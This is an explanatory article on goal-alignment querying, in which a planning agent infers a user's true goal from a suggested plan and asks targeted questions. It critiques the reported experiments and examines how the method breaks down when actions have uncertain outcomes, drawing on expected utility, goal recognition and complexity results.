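# Asking humans about their goals when outcomes are uncertain

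## What is goal-alignment querying, and how does it work when outcomes are certain?

Goal-alignment querying is a way for a planning system to find out what a person wants when their instructions are incomplete. The system, called the agent, receives a goal and a suggestion for how to reach it. It uses these to infer what result the person has in mind, then asks about individual features of that result until it has a plan that is guaranteed to satisfy the person. The method comes from research on value alignment, the problem of making sure that when an AI system pursues its specified objective, it also serves its user's true objective. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes the method for the simplest kind of planning, where every action has one known outcome.

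Work on value alignment tends to express objectives as reward functions, which attach numbers to what the agent does or brings about, and to study how badly people write these functions. Mechergui and Sreedharan think this overlooks a more basic cause of misalignment. People base their instructions on what they believe the agent can do, and those beliefs may be wrong. An agent that instead interprets the instructions using accurate knowledge of its abilities will then misread them. Mechergui and Sreedharan removed rewards and chance from the problem because they hoped to study this cause by itself.

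### Planning problems, with and without chance

A planning problem starts from a list of fluents, facts about the world that are true or false at a given moment: the kettle is full, the tea is made, the ladder stands by the cupboard. A state settles every fluent on the list one way or the other, so n fluents allow 2ⁿ states. Actions move the world between states. Each action has preconditions (fluents that must be true before the agent can act), add effects (fluents it makes true) and delete effects (fluents it makes false). If the preconditions hold in a state s, the action leads to the new state

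s′ = (s \ delete effects) ∪ add effects

and if they do not hold, the agent cannot perform the action at all. The problem also has a start state and a goal. The goal is a set of fluents, and every state in which all of them are true counts as a goal state, whatever else is true there. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a goal state. Mechergui and Sreedharan let each action cost 1, so the cost of a plan is its length, and an optimal plan is one that no other plan undercuts.

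A goal does not restrict the fluents outside it, so an agent looking for the shortest plan will leave those fluents with whatever values that plan produces.

Goal-alignment querying uses two models of the same task. The agent's model contains the actions it can actually perform and the start state as it knows it, while the human's model contains what the human believes those actions and that start state to be. Both models use the same list of fluents. Sreedharan and others had earlier used this pair of models, in what they call human-aware AI, to explain agent behavior that puzzles the user. The agent finds the difference between the models that accounts for the user's puzzlement and tells the user about it. Mechergui and Sreedharan reverse this process by having the agent use the difference to reconstruct what the user was expecting.

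A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds chance to planning. It also has states and actions, but an action now has a probability of leading to each possible next state, and rewards record how good or bad things are along the way. "Markov" means that the present state is assumed to contain everything about the past that helps to predict the next state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) gives the example of an office robot that tries to move to the next location, gets there 90% of the time and stays put the other 10%. A fixed sequence of actions suits the robot badly, because nobody can tell in advance where it will be at step three. It needs a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Deterministic planning is the special case in which every action leads to a single next state with probability 1.

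When outcomes are uncertain, a policy may reach the goal often but not always, or by a route that sometimes ends in disaster. Boutilier and colleagues therefore describe the aim as high expected utility rather than a guarantee of reaching the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility as a weighted average, in which the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much one prefers it) is weighted by that outcome's probability.

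EU(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × u(outcome)

If a delivered coffee is worth 10 and no coffee is worth 0, a policy that delivers coffee with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 8, so it is worse than a policy that is certain to produce an outcome worth 9.

The usual justification for averaging over outcomes, rather than looking at the worst or most likely one, is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences over lotteries, that is, gambles with stated odds. The theorem assumes that the person can rank any two lotteries; that the rankings are transitive; that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses their order (independence); and that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its chance is small enough (continuity, which lecture notes from Columbia University list as the Archimedean axiom). Under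 these assumptions, abramdemski explains in *VNM Theorem*, some utility function represents the preferences, meaning that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The theorem does not guarantee that real people meet the four assumptions, and a particular person's utilities still have to be found out.

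### A cup of tea and a ladder

Mechergui and Sreedharan explain their method with an example that involves no probabilities. A user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The stated goal is a single fluent, "the tea is made". The robot's shortest plan is to use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user was hoping for good leaves, but either forgot to mention them or never considered that the robot might use anything else.

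The user also suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves, and make the tea. The user does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders.

Taken literally, the goal leads to bad tea and the suggested plan fails. The plan is still very useful, because people don't ask for a ladder to reach the bottom of a cupboard. If the robot knows what the user believes about the kitchen and the robot's abilities, it can try to infer what the user expected the ladder to achieve, then look for its own way to achieve it.

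Let G be the stated goal and G⁺ the true goal, which includes everything the human wants the outcome to satisfy. G is *misaligned* with G⁺, for a given agent, if some sequence of actions in the agent's model ends in a state that satisfies G but not G⁺. One such sequence is enough, even if the agent would never choose it. Whether a goal is misaligned also depends on the agent. The same request for tea would be aligned for an agent whose kitchen contained only good leaves.

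In the *human-aware goal alignment problem*, the agent is given its own model, the human's model, the stated goal, and the suggested plan, and it may ask of any fluent whether it belongs to G⁺. It has to find a plan that reaches all of G⁺ in its own model, if one exists, with as few questions as possible.

One questionable assumption on that list is that the agent has the human's complete model before it asks anything. Mechergui and Sreedharan adopt this convention from human-aware planning and later name relaxing it as future work. The assumption matters because every inference about what the user was thinking depends on that model.

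### Why the expected state limits the search

The agent simulates the suggested plan in the human's model. In that model the robot can climb, so the plan runs to its end and produces a final state E, called the expected state. In the tea example, E would include the facts that the tea is made and contains water, that the good leaves went into it, that the ladder stands by the cupboard, and that the robot used the ladder.

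The central claim is that the true goal lies somewhere between the stated goal and this state:

G ⊆ G⁺ ⊆ E

The left half holds because the user's request, though incomplete, included nothing unwanted. The right half holds because the user suggested the plan as a way to get what they want. If some wanted fluent were false at the end of the plan as the user imagines it, they would have suggested a different plan. This argument doesn't depend on whether the robot can carry out the plan or what state the plan would actually produce, so a user's suggestion can be good evidence of what they want even when it rests on a false belief.

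It does require the human to reason correctly within their own model. Mechergui and Sreedharan explicitly assume that people may be unable to spell out their objective, but can recognise a state that meets it and may be able to reason about how to get there. If a user forgets a step or misjudges what their plan would lead to in their own model, they may want something that is not in E, and then the upper bound fails. Mechergui and Sreedharan list faulty reasoning among the reasons why people state the wrong goal, but their formal definition assumes that the suggested plan works in the human's model. It therefore covers mistakes about the robot but not mistakes in the plan itself.

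An upper bound is useful straight away. If the agent can reach a state in which everything in E is true, it doesn't need to work out what the user really wants, because E contains all of G⁺. The agent's plan may look nothing like the suggested one, since only the outcome has to match. This differs from explicable planning, an older technique in which the agent tries to behave as the user expects.

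Goals as defined above can only require fluents to be true, so they cannot directly express what the user wants to avoid, such as a scratched cupboard. The fix is to add an opposite for each such fluent ("the cupboard is not scratched"), which can then belong to E and to G⁺ like any other. This has a drawback that Mechergui and Sreedharan do not dwell on. If every fluent gets an opposite, E specifies every fact about the world, and achieving all of it means reproducing the imagined state exactly. The more side effects the agent guards against, the more often it will need to ask questions. Conditions on how the agent reaches the goal can be encoded in a similar way. For example, "the robot used the ladder" can be a fluent that becomes true when the robot uses the ladder and stays true through the final state.

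### Which questions can work

When the robot cannot achieve all of E, it has to find out which parts matter. Mechergui and Sreedharan think that simply asking whether tea is all the user wants is bound to fail, and they have a good reason. The gap between G and G⁺ comes partly from forgetting, but much of it comes from what the user takes for granted about the task. No one who orders tea specifies that it should contain water, because no one imagines tea without water, and asking them again to complete the list will not bring it to mind.

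Asking about a named fluent, as in "Would you mind if the tea were made without water?", avoids the problem. The user doesn't have to search their memory or imagine strange ways of making tea. The agent has already done that, so the user only has to react. The formal treatment assumes that the human answers every such question correctly, with yes if the fluent belongs to G⁺ and no otherwise.

The cost is that there are many fluents, and most questions about them are tiresome or silly. Hence the interest in asking few.

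### The procedure

The algorithm goes like this.

1. Check that the agent can achieve the stated goal G. If it cannot, report that no plan exists.
2. Check whether the agent can reach a state in which all of E is true. If so, return that plan and ask nothing.
3. Otherwise put all the fluents that are in E but not in G into a queue, with the most valuable question first.
4. Ask about the fluent at the head of the queue. If the answer is yes, add it to the set of confirmed fluents and check that the agent can still achieve G together with everything confirmed so far. If it cannot, report that no plan exists.
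5. If the answer is no, drop the fluent and check whether the agent can now achieve G, the confirmed fluents and all the fluents still in the queue. If it can, return that plan. If not, go back to step 4.

Questioning can therefore end early in three ways. The human may say yes to a fluent that the agent cannot achieve, or to several fluents that it could achieve separately but not together. In either case, the agent knows that it cannot satisfy the human and can say so instead of delivering something that only looks right. Questioning can also end when the agent finds a plan that achieves every confirmed fluent and every fluent it has not yet asked about, because the remaining answers no longer matter.

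Only a no can lead to success before the queue runs out, because it shortens the list of things to achieve. A yes moves a fluent from "possibly wanted" to "certainly wanted", so the list stays the same length. In the tea example, the robot needs to hear that the user does not care whether it uses the ladder. It can then aim for everything else at once, including good leaves, water and, if it can carry a ladder, having the ladder by the cupboard, even though that serves no purpose.

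That last detail shows that the method can be wasteful. The plan has to achieve a superset of the true goal, so the agent may put extra effort into by-products that nobody wanted in order to ask fewer questions. This is harmless in the tea example, but Mechergui and Sreedharan count only the questions, so their measure doesn't penalize longer plans.

The procedure is complete, meaning it finds a satisfactory plan whenever one exists. In the worst case, it queries the human about every fluent in the queue, which determines G⁺ exactly and leaves an ordinary planning problem.

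### How likely is it that the human wants a given fluent?

To order the queue, the agent needs a guess about each fluent before it asks. Mechergui and Sreedharan take this guess from goal recognition, the study of how to infer people's goals from their actions.

Their model is the one in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010). An observer sees some of a person's actions and has a list of goals the person might be pursuing. For each goal, a planner computes the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the odds of seeing these actions given the goal are exp(−βΔ), where β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the observer expects people to prefer low-cost plans. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each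 goal.

Suppose a walker on a grid can move only along rows and columns, and its first step is up. Its destination could be straight up, up and to the left, or up and to the right. The step is on a shortest path to all three. But a walker headed for either side could just as well have started with a sideways step, while one headed straight up would have needed a detour to start any other way. The destination straight up is therefore the most probable.

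Ramírez and Geffner state two assumptions behind the formula. The first, which they call very reasonable, is that people are more likely to follow lower-cost plans. The second, which they admit is an approximation, is that the best plan of each kind, fitting the observations or not, can represent all plans of that kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula treats fitting and not fitting as equally likely, when the ratio should be one to three. The approximation did little harm in their tests. With an exact planner and half of the hidden plan's actions visible, the true goal was among those rated most likely in every problem, across six domains.

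Other researchers have simplified the comparison. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes the general idea as setting the cost of the observed plan against the cost of an optimal plan for each goal, and Mechergui and Sreedharan use a formula of this plainer sort. For a fluent f in the expected state,

p(f ∈ G⁺) ∝ exp(−β × |C(suggested plan) − C(best plan for G and f)|)

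where the human's model supplies both costs. The thinking is that the suggested plan is often longer than the stated goal requires. If adding f to the goal would make a plan of that length necessary, then f explains the extra length, and the human probably wants it. (The bars for absolute value are there for form only. The suggested plan itself achieves G and f in the human's model, so the best plan for them can never cost more.)

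Some invented numbers for the tea example show how it behaves. The suggested plan has five actions, and β is 1. If the human's model also contains the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, two actions would be enough to make tea of some kind.

| Fluent | Best plan in the human's model | Unexplained actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves went into the tea | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot used the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
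| The ladder stands by the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The formula ranks the leaves and the ladder highest, as Mechergui and Sreedharan report for their own version of the example. The two tie because, in the human's model, reaching the leaves requires the ladder. The question to the human is used to distinguish between them.

Water has a low weight in the bottom row, even though the user wants it, because the formula measures how well a fluent explains the detour. Every way of making tea involves water, so water explains none of the detour. The low weight doesn't harm the final plan, since the agent keeps aiming for a fluent until the human has said no to it. But one should be careful about reading these weights as probabilities that the user wants each fluent.

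The formula has two other weaknesses. If the user doesn't know that the poor leaves exist, the five-action plan is the shortest way to make any tea in the human's model, so there is no detour to explain and every fluent gets a weight of 1. Mechergui and Sreedharan's story allows for such a user. The formula also considers fluents one at a time. If a user wants both good leaves and a particular cup, and each requires its own detour, neither wish alone explains the plan the user suggests, so both get weights that are too low.

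### Which question comes first?

With a probability for each fluent, the value of asking about f is an average over the two possible answers:

V(ask f) = p(f ∈ G⁺) × V(f ∈ G⁺) + (1 − p(f ∈ G⁺)) × V(f ∉ G⁺)

This is called an approximate value of information, a term from decision theory for the rise in expected utility from hearing an answer before acting. The setting has no utility, so certainty is used instead. V is 1 when the agent is certain that it can satisfy the true goal or certain that it cannot. Otherwise, V is the probability that the true goal is out of reach plus the probability that a single plan achieves it.

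Computing this exactly would mean testing every set of fluents between G and E, so Mechergui and Sreedharan replace it with something cheap that they argue is a lower bound. Let B be the set of fluents in E that the agent cannot make true together, the blocking fluents. Then

- V(f ∈ G⁺) is 1 if the agent cannot achieve f, and otherwise the product of the probabilities of all the fluents in B;
- V(f ∉ G⁺) is the product of the probabilities of all the fluents in B except f.

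The products treat the fluents as independent, as the published proof assumes. An earlier version, *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), relied on the stronger assumption that if the agent can achieve a fluent alone, it can also achieve it along with the others. Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that this may be false.

For a fluent outside B, both answers have the same value, the product over B, so all these fluents tie. A fluent inside B never scores lower than that. The agent therefore asks about the blocking fluents first, and the formula does not rank the rest. This seems right, because the agent was going to achieve the rest anyway, and asking about them would rarely change what it does.

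It also makes one of the reported results puzzling. In the tea example, Mechergui and Sreedharan take B to contain only the use of the ladder. On the formulas as printed, the ladder question should never rank below any other, and once the user has said no to the ladder, the robot can plan for everything else and stop. One question should therefore be enough, but they report an average of 4.2 over ten runs, with a maximum of 8. The program may have used the weights from the goal-recognition formula directly as probabilities, though this is a guess about the code. The ladder's weight is exactly 1 when the suggested plan is the shortest one that uses the ladder, and in that case every question in the example scores 1 and the order is arbitrary. With eight fluents in the queue, an arbitrary order would take 4.5 questions on average to reach the ladder, which is close to the reported figure.

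### How hard is the problem?

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that one version of goal alignment, deciding whether the agent can find a satisfactory plan with at most K questions, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. Its hardest problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved this.

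The result rests on *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994), which showed that deciding whether a deterministic planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The problem lies within PSPACE even though a plan may be exponentially long. To check whether a plan of length N leads from one state to another, one can try every state as a halfway point and check each half the same way, which requires keeping only one state in memory for each time N can be halved. The problem is also as hard as anything in PSPACE, because one can write each step of a memory-limited computer as a planning action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation succeeds. Bylander found that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

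Goal alignment is at least as hard as planning, because any planning problem can be turned into a goal alignment problem. The planning problem becomes the agent's model, and its goal becomes the true goal. The human's model is overly optimistic, with one action that has no preconditions and makes the whole goal true at once, and the suggested plan consists of that action. The agent may ask as many questions as there are fluents. It can solve this goal alignment problem if and only if the original planning problem has a solution.

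The paper takes this as confirmation that a hard problem remains even without the usual complications of value alignment. That is true, but the difficulty in the proof comes from planning, not from a limit on questions, since the agent may ask about everything. The argument leaves open how hard it is to choose questions well when planning takes no computation. PSPACE-hardness also concerns the worst case. Planners handle many large problems in seconds, and the algorithm above relies on that, since it calls a planner after nearly every answer.

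### What the tests found

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems from the International Planning Competition, five from each of five standard domains: Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Driverlog, Elevators, Logistics and Rover. They ran each problem ten times. They used the competition's goal as the true goal and deleted one randomly chosen part of it to get the stated goal. The agent's model was the competition's description of the actions, and the human's model was the same description with preconditions and delete effects removed at random. The program answered each question by looking it up in the true goal, so no people took part.

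For comparison they used the number of questions it would take to ask about every fluent in E that is not already in G. In 13 of the 25 problems the algorithm asked nothing at all, because the agent could achieve the whole expected state. The other 12 look like this:

| Domain | Problems with no questions | Fluents in the queue, other problems | Average questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 7, 3, 7, 4, 8 | 6.4, 2.6, 5.9, 3.8, 7.3 |
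| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 23 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 25, 24 | 14, 6.7 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 12, 12, 12 | 10.8, 9.8, 10.3 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 55 | 29.3 |

The whole exchange took between 0.7 and 35 seconds on average, which the authors consider fast enough for use with a person waiting.

Strikingly, the agent needed no questions in 13 of the 25 problems. These include the largest, a Rover instance with 69 fluents in doubt, where it still guaranteed the user's satisfaction. Asking about everything would have taken 598 questions over the 25 problems, and the algorithm asked about 121. Of the 477 questions saved, 406 came from those 13 problems, which step 2 solved before any ranking of fluents. The part of the method that chooses questions saved the other 71.

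Even those 71 may have little to do with the ranking. The agent stops asking as soon as it has a plan that covers what is left, which would save questions in any order. If a single fluent stands in the way, a random order finds it after 12 questions on average in a queue of 23, after 13 in a queue of 25, and after 28 in a queue of 55. The algorithm needed 14.1, 14 and 29.3. Some of these problems may have several blocking fluents, in which case a random order would do worse than these averages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking helps. A run with a shuffled queue would have settled this, but Mechergui and Sreedharan do not report one.

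In Blocksworld, the method asked 26 questions, only slightly fewer than the 29 needed to ask about everything. The authors attribute this to there being few fluents in the final states, and conclude that the method works best in large problems, where asking about everything is impractical. Size is surely part of the explanation but can't be all of it, since two Logistics problems with 13 uncertain fluents needed no questions, while three with 12 needed about ten each. The deciding factor is whether the agent can achieve the expected state, which depends on how the human's model is wrong.

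The set-up also favours the method in some ways. Removing preconditions and delete effects makes actions easier to perform and less disruptive, so the simulated human nearly always overestimates the agent and never overlooks an ability it has. Only one part of the goal is ever missing. The true goal and the agent's model both come from the same competition problem, which presumably has a solution, so the agent can always satisfy the user. The tests therefore don't measure how many questions the algorithm needs to discover that it cannot satisfy the user, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

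### The extension its authors asked for

Mechergui and Sreedharan end by proposing future work, starting with an extension to more complex settings, "including decision-theoretic ones". They also propose trying other models of how humans make decisions and dropping the assumption that the agent knows the human's model. Mechergui's (2024) master's thesis, also titled *Goal Alignment*, presents the same algorithm and results and repeats the proposal to extend the work to more complex settings.

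The authors maintain that the problems they formalised are equally present in more complex settings, and they offer the deterministic framework as a foundation for studying them. Their claim about the problems is hard to dispute, since people misjudge machines at least as badly when chance is involved. It is less clear whether the solution carries over. Ramírez and Geffner, whose formula it uses, describe their own approach as limited to deterministic actions and a fully known starting point. The paper's two authors later returned to the question with a method for Markov decision processes that asks about states instead of fluents.

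## Which steps fail when actions have uncertain outcomes?

We can add chance to the tea example. The good leaves are now on the top shelf, where the robot can reach them, but one time in five it knocks the tin onto the teapot and there is no tea. The plain leaves are on the bottom shelf, which the robot can always reach safely. The user suggests the top shelf. Suppose for now that the user knows these odds as well as the robot does.

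Let good tea be worth 1 to the user, no tea 0, and plain tea u, a number between 0 and 1. Fixing the first two values sets the scale, so only u is left to find out. The top shelf has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and the bottom shelf has u, so the robot should choose the top shelf only if u is below 0.8. The value of u is close to 0 for someone who finds plain tea undrinkable, but might be 0.95 for someone who mainly wants a hot drink.

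It is hard to act on what the user wants when a failed attempt rules out the alternative, as it does here by breaking the teapot. If the tin fell harmlessly, the robot could try the top shelf first and make plain tea if that failed. This plan would be worth 0.8 + 0.2u, which is more than u for every user with u below 1, so the robot would hardly need to know u.

### From a plan to a policy

The deterministic method starts by simulating the user's plan in the user's model. When outcomes are uncertain, that simulation can stop partway. If the plan is "take the tin, put the leaves in the pot, pour the water" and the pot breaks, the second step can't be carried out. To avoid this, the user would have to supply a policy covering every state the robot might end up in, and nobody gives directions that way. The agent therefore has to guess what the user would want in the missing branches, which is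 the kind of thing it was trying to learn.

The missing branches can matter a lot. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, gives the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time, and an attempt at the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. Digging twice and then building succeeds with probability 0.4375. Digging until there is a moat, up to three times, and then building succeeds with probability 0.46875 and takes only 1.75 digs on average. Continuing until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1. A user who says "dig a moat and build a castle" could mean any of these plans.

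In Mechergui and Sreedharan's later method for MDPs, from *Expectation Alignment* (2024), the user provides a reward function instead of a plan. The agent then works out which policies would be optimal for that reward function in the user's model.

### The expected state splits up

Even a complete policy no longer leads to a single expected state E. In the tea example, the policy has a 0.8 probability of producing tea made from good leaves and a 0.2 probability of ending with a broken teapot and no tea. So the bound on the true goal, G ⊆ G⁺ ⊆ E, needs a replacement for E.

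One candidate is the intersection of the possible end states, which contains only the fluents that are true in every one. This set is too small because it leaves out even the user's stated goal, "the tea is made", which is false in one of the two end states.

The union, which contains every fluent that is true in at least one end state, is too large. It contains everything the user wants, but also "the teapot is broken", which the agent would have to treat as a possible goal of the user. If fluents have opposites, as they must for the method to guard against side effects, the union also contains "the teapot is not broken". No state satisfies both, so the agent can never avoid asking questions by achieving the whole union.

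The argument for the original bound supports a narrower bound than the union. People suggest a policy because it might achieve what they want, so at least one possible end state should contain all of G⁺. Only end states that contain G qualify, which rules out the one with the broken teapot and leaves the agent with the same set it would have had if outcomes were certain.

This repair works less well when success can take several forms. Suppose the top shelf held two unmarked tins, one of good leaves and one of plain. Both end states would include tea, but only one would include good leaves. Their intersection omits the good leaves, which were the user's reason for suggesting the top shelf, and their union may again contain opposites. The repair also treats the true goal as all or nothing, so it cannot represent a user who would settle for plain tea.

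Another option is to keep only the most likely end state. Planning researchers have tried a similar simplification, called determinization, which removes chance from the problem. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) tested FF-Replan, a planner of this kind, and found that it did significantly worse than planners that reason about the probabilities. When FF-Replan could choose among all of an action's outcomes, it often relied on unlikely ones. If a ball placed on a cube sometimes falls onto the table, such a planner can treat placing it on the cube as a way to get it onto the table.

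Keeping only the most probable outcome of each action did not solve the problem. Often two or three outcomes were about equally probable, and sometimes the result one would intuitively expect was split into several improbable outcomes that differed only in irrelevant details. An expected state could be wrong for the same reason. If success in the tea example had five equally likely versions, depending on where the tin ends up, each would have a probability of 0.16, and the most likely single end state would be the broken teapot, at 0.2.

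Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) continue work on goal alignment in the setting where E is a single state. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, they have language models ask the questions and guess the user's hidden goals, but their planning problems are deterministic, and they also assume the true goal is a subset of the final state the user expects.

### Achievable to what degree?

At nearly every step of the deterministic algorithm, the agent has to know whether it can achieve a certain set of fluents. When outcomes are uncertain, the answer is a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be. Littman and colleagues count a plan as successful if it reaches a goal state with a probability above some threshold.

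No threshold makes the algorithm work for everyone in the tea example. If the threshold is below 0.8, tea with good leaves counts as achievable, so the robot asks nothing and tries the top shelf. If the threshold is 0.8 or higher, the robot asks whether the user wants good leaves and, if the user says yes, reports that no plan exists. A user with u = 0.95 therefore gets either a gamble worth 0.8 or no tea, when the robot could have made them a cup worth 0.95. The algorithm chooses the bottom shelf only for users who say they don't care about good leaves.

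With a threshold, it is also unclear what it would mean for a user to want a goal with a given probability. If the designer picks the threshold, they build an attitude to risk into the algorithm without asking the user about it.

The original agent gave up when a yes put the goal out of its reach. When outcomes are uncertain, each additional yes can lower the agent's best chance of success but never raise it. If the agent requires a minimum probability of success, such as 0.8, it will conclude that no plan exists even if the last yes only lowered its best chance from 0.81 to 0.79. Checking fluents separately is also a poor way to estimate the chance of achieving them together. If one policy achieves each of three fluents with probability 0.9, it may achieve all three with any probability from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how often the failures coincide. If each fluent requires a different policy,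 the probability of achieving all three may be 0.

The measure for ranking questions has a related problem, because it rewards certainty about whether the agent can satisfy the user. A robot that knew everything about a user with u = 0.1 would still fail to give them tea one time in five. The agent therefore can't use certainty about success in place of utility, and it needs a different criterion for when to stop asking.

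*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the old rule in a later method for MDPs. The agent can stop asking once it has a policy that achieves every state the user might still care about. A policy achieves these states if every run that reaches the goal passes through all of them, regardless of how often runs reach the goal. The agent also prefers policies with a better and quicker route to the goal, but only as a secondary objective. The method penalizes one question more than the agent could gain from a better route, so the agent never asks an extra question to improve its odds of reaching the goal.

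### Why aiming for everything is no longer safe

When outcomes are certain, the shortcut of achieving everything in E without asking adds at most a few actions. Here, aiming for tea with good leaves reduces the chance of getting any tea from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the user doesn't care about the leaves and mentioned the top shelf only because they had seen a tin there. The robot could have made them tea with certainty, but without asking, it takes a one-in-five risk of failure to get leaves they don't care about.

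The risk grows with the number of by-products. Suppose E includes five things the user has no interest in, and each brings an independent 5% risk of ruining the task. The probability that none of them ruins it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A longer list of possible wishes made the deterministic agent more careful, but when outcomes are uncertain, it can make the agent less likely to do what the user asked.

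This is a serious loss, because the shortcut accounted for most of the questions that the algorithm saved in Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests.

The shortcut remains safe in one case, when P*(E) = P*(G), where P*(X) is the highest probability with which the agent can make everything in X true. Aiming for everything then gives the agent the best possible chance of achieving G⁺. A policy that achieves E with probability P*(E) achieves G⁺ at least as often, and no policy can achieve G⁺ more often than P*(G), because G⁺ includes G. Deterministic problems always meet this condition when E is achievable, since both probabilities are then 1. The tea example does not meet it, because P*(E) is 0.8 and P*(G) is 1.

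The gap between the two probabilities also bounds how much the user can lose from the shortcut. If they get a utility of 1 from the full true goal, 0 from any outcome that misses the stated goal, and something in between from any other outcome, they lose at most P*(G) − P*(E) in expected utility. In the tea example this bound is 0.2, which is what the user who doesn't care about the leaves loses.

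### What a yes leaves out

Suppose the robot asks, "Do you want good leaves?" Every user with u below 1 says yes, because they all prefer good tea to plain. But the robot should go to the top shelf for a user with u = 0.1 and to the bottom shelf for a user with u = 0.95. Rephrasing the question as "Would you mind plain leaves?" doesn't help, because the robot still learns only which tea the user prefers, not by how much.

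The odds can also reverse what the robot should do after a yes. If it could get the good leaves down only three times in ten, the user would still say yes, but the robot should choose the bottom shelf for anyone with u above 0.3. A no is much more useful because it means that u = 1, so the robot can make plain tea and stop asking.

The deterministic method's last resort, asking about every fluent, doesn't help either, because a user can answer every question truthfully without revealing u. The number of unknowns grows with the number of fluents. Four fluents allow 16 combinations, so a utility function over them can have up to 14 unknown numbers once the zero and the unit are fixed, while four yes-or-no answers only sort the fluents into wanted and unwanted. Even if each fluent added a fixed amount of utility, three ratios would still be unknown.

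### Detours that guard against failure

When things can go wrong, a roundabout plan is weaker evidence of a hidden goal, because people also take extra steps as a precaution.

Suppose the user tells the robot to put a cushion under the shelf, take down the good leaves, and make tea. The cushion is there to catch the tin if it falls. If the robot ignores the odds and counts actions as before, tea with good leaves needs only two actions, so wanting the good leaves explains only two of the three. With β = 1, that goal gets a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37. "The cushion is under the shelf" explains all three actions and gets a weight of 1. The robot concludes that the user cares more about the cushion's position than about the leaves.

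A precaution of this kind can be part of the best plan even when the stated goal is the only goal. *POrTAL* (2025), a paper on planning under uncertainty, describes a robot that has to find a cup. The cup may be on the desk, but the best plan is to check the kitchen table on the way there, so that the robot doesn't have to turn back if the desk is empty. An observer who assumed the cup was on the desk would wonder why the robot checked the kitchen table.

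Goal recognition can account for uncertain outcomes by using a plan's expected cost instead of its length. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* extends Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method in this way. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent can't see the full state. For each goal the person might have, a planner computes the expected cost of reaching it after each possible action. The observer assumes the person tends to choose actions with a low expected cost.

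Their example is a man looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. B is in drawer 1 with probability 0.1, drawer 2 with 0.6 and drawer 3 with 0.3. When he looks straight at an item, he has a 20% chance of missing it. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again.

| Goal | Probability beforehand | Probability afterwards |
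|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The most likely explanation is that he wants A, failed to see it the first time, and is checking again. His extra effort makes the more ambitious goal slightly less probable, because the chance that he missed something already explains the extra effort.

This method would have trouble with the cushion, though. Ramírez and Geffner note that optimal policies are well defined if the goal can be reached from every state, but the user can't make tea with a broken teapot. The expected cost of insisting on good leaves is then infinite with or without the cushion, so the method can't explain why the user bothered with it. One could assign failure a finite cost, but that cost would have to reflect how bad the user thinks it is to have no tea, which is the kind of information the agent lacks. The method also assumes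 that the agent and the user share a model. A user who overestimates the danger will take precautions that look pointless to an agent with the right odds.

### How much harder does planning become?

Which steps fail depends on how we describe the problem. We can list an MDP's states one by one, with a table of transition probabilities for each action, or describe them with fluents, as in deterministic planning. A description with fluents can be exponentially shorter, which matters because computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of its description.

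*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that when states are listed explicitly, linear programming can construct policies for many kinds of MDP in polynomial time. When states are described by fluents, planning is harder. Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that deciding whether a successful plan exists is then EXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. If the plan is limited to polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

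The table compares these results, and others from Littman and colleagues, with deterministic planning. They assume the agent always knows which state it is in. "Good enough" means succeeding with a probability above the threshold.

| Task | Certain outcomes, fluents | Uncertain outcomes, fluents | Uncertain outcomes, listed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a good enough plan? | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete | P-complete |
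| Is there one with polynomially many steps? | in NP | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| Is a given fixed sequence of actions good enough? | polynomial time | PP-complete | polynomial time |
| Is there a good enough fixed sequence of limited length? | in NP | NPᴾᴾ-complete | NP-complete |

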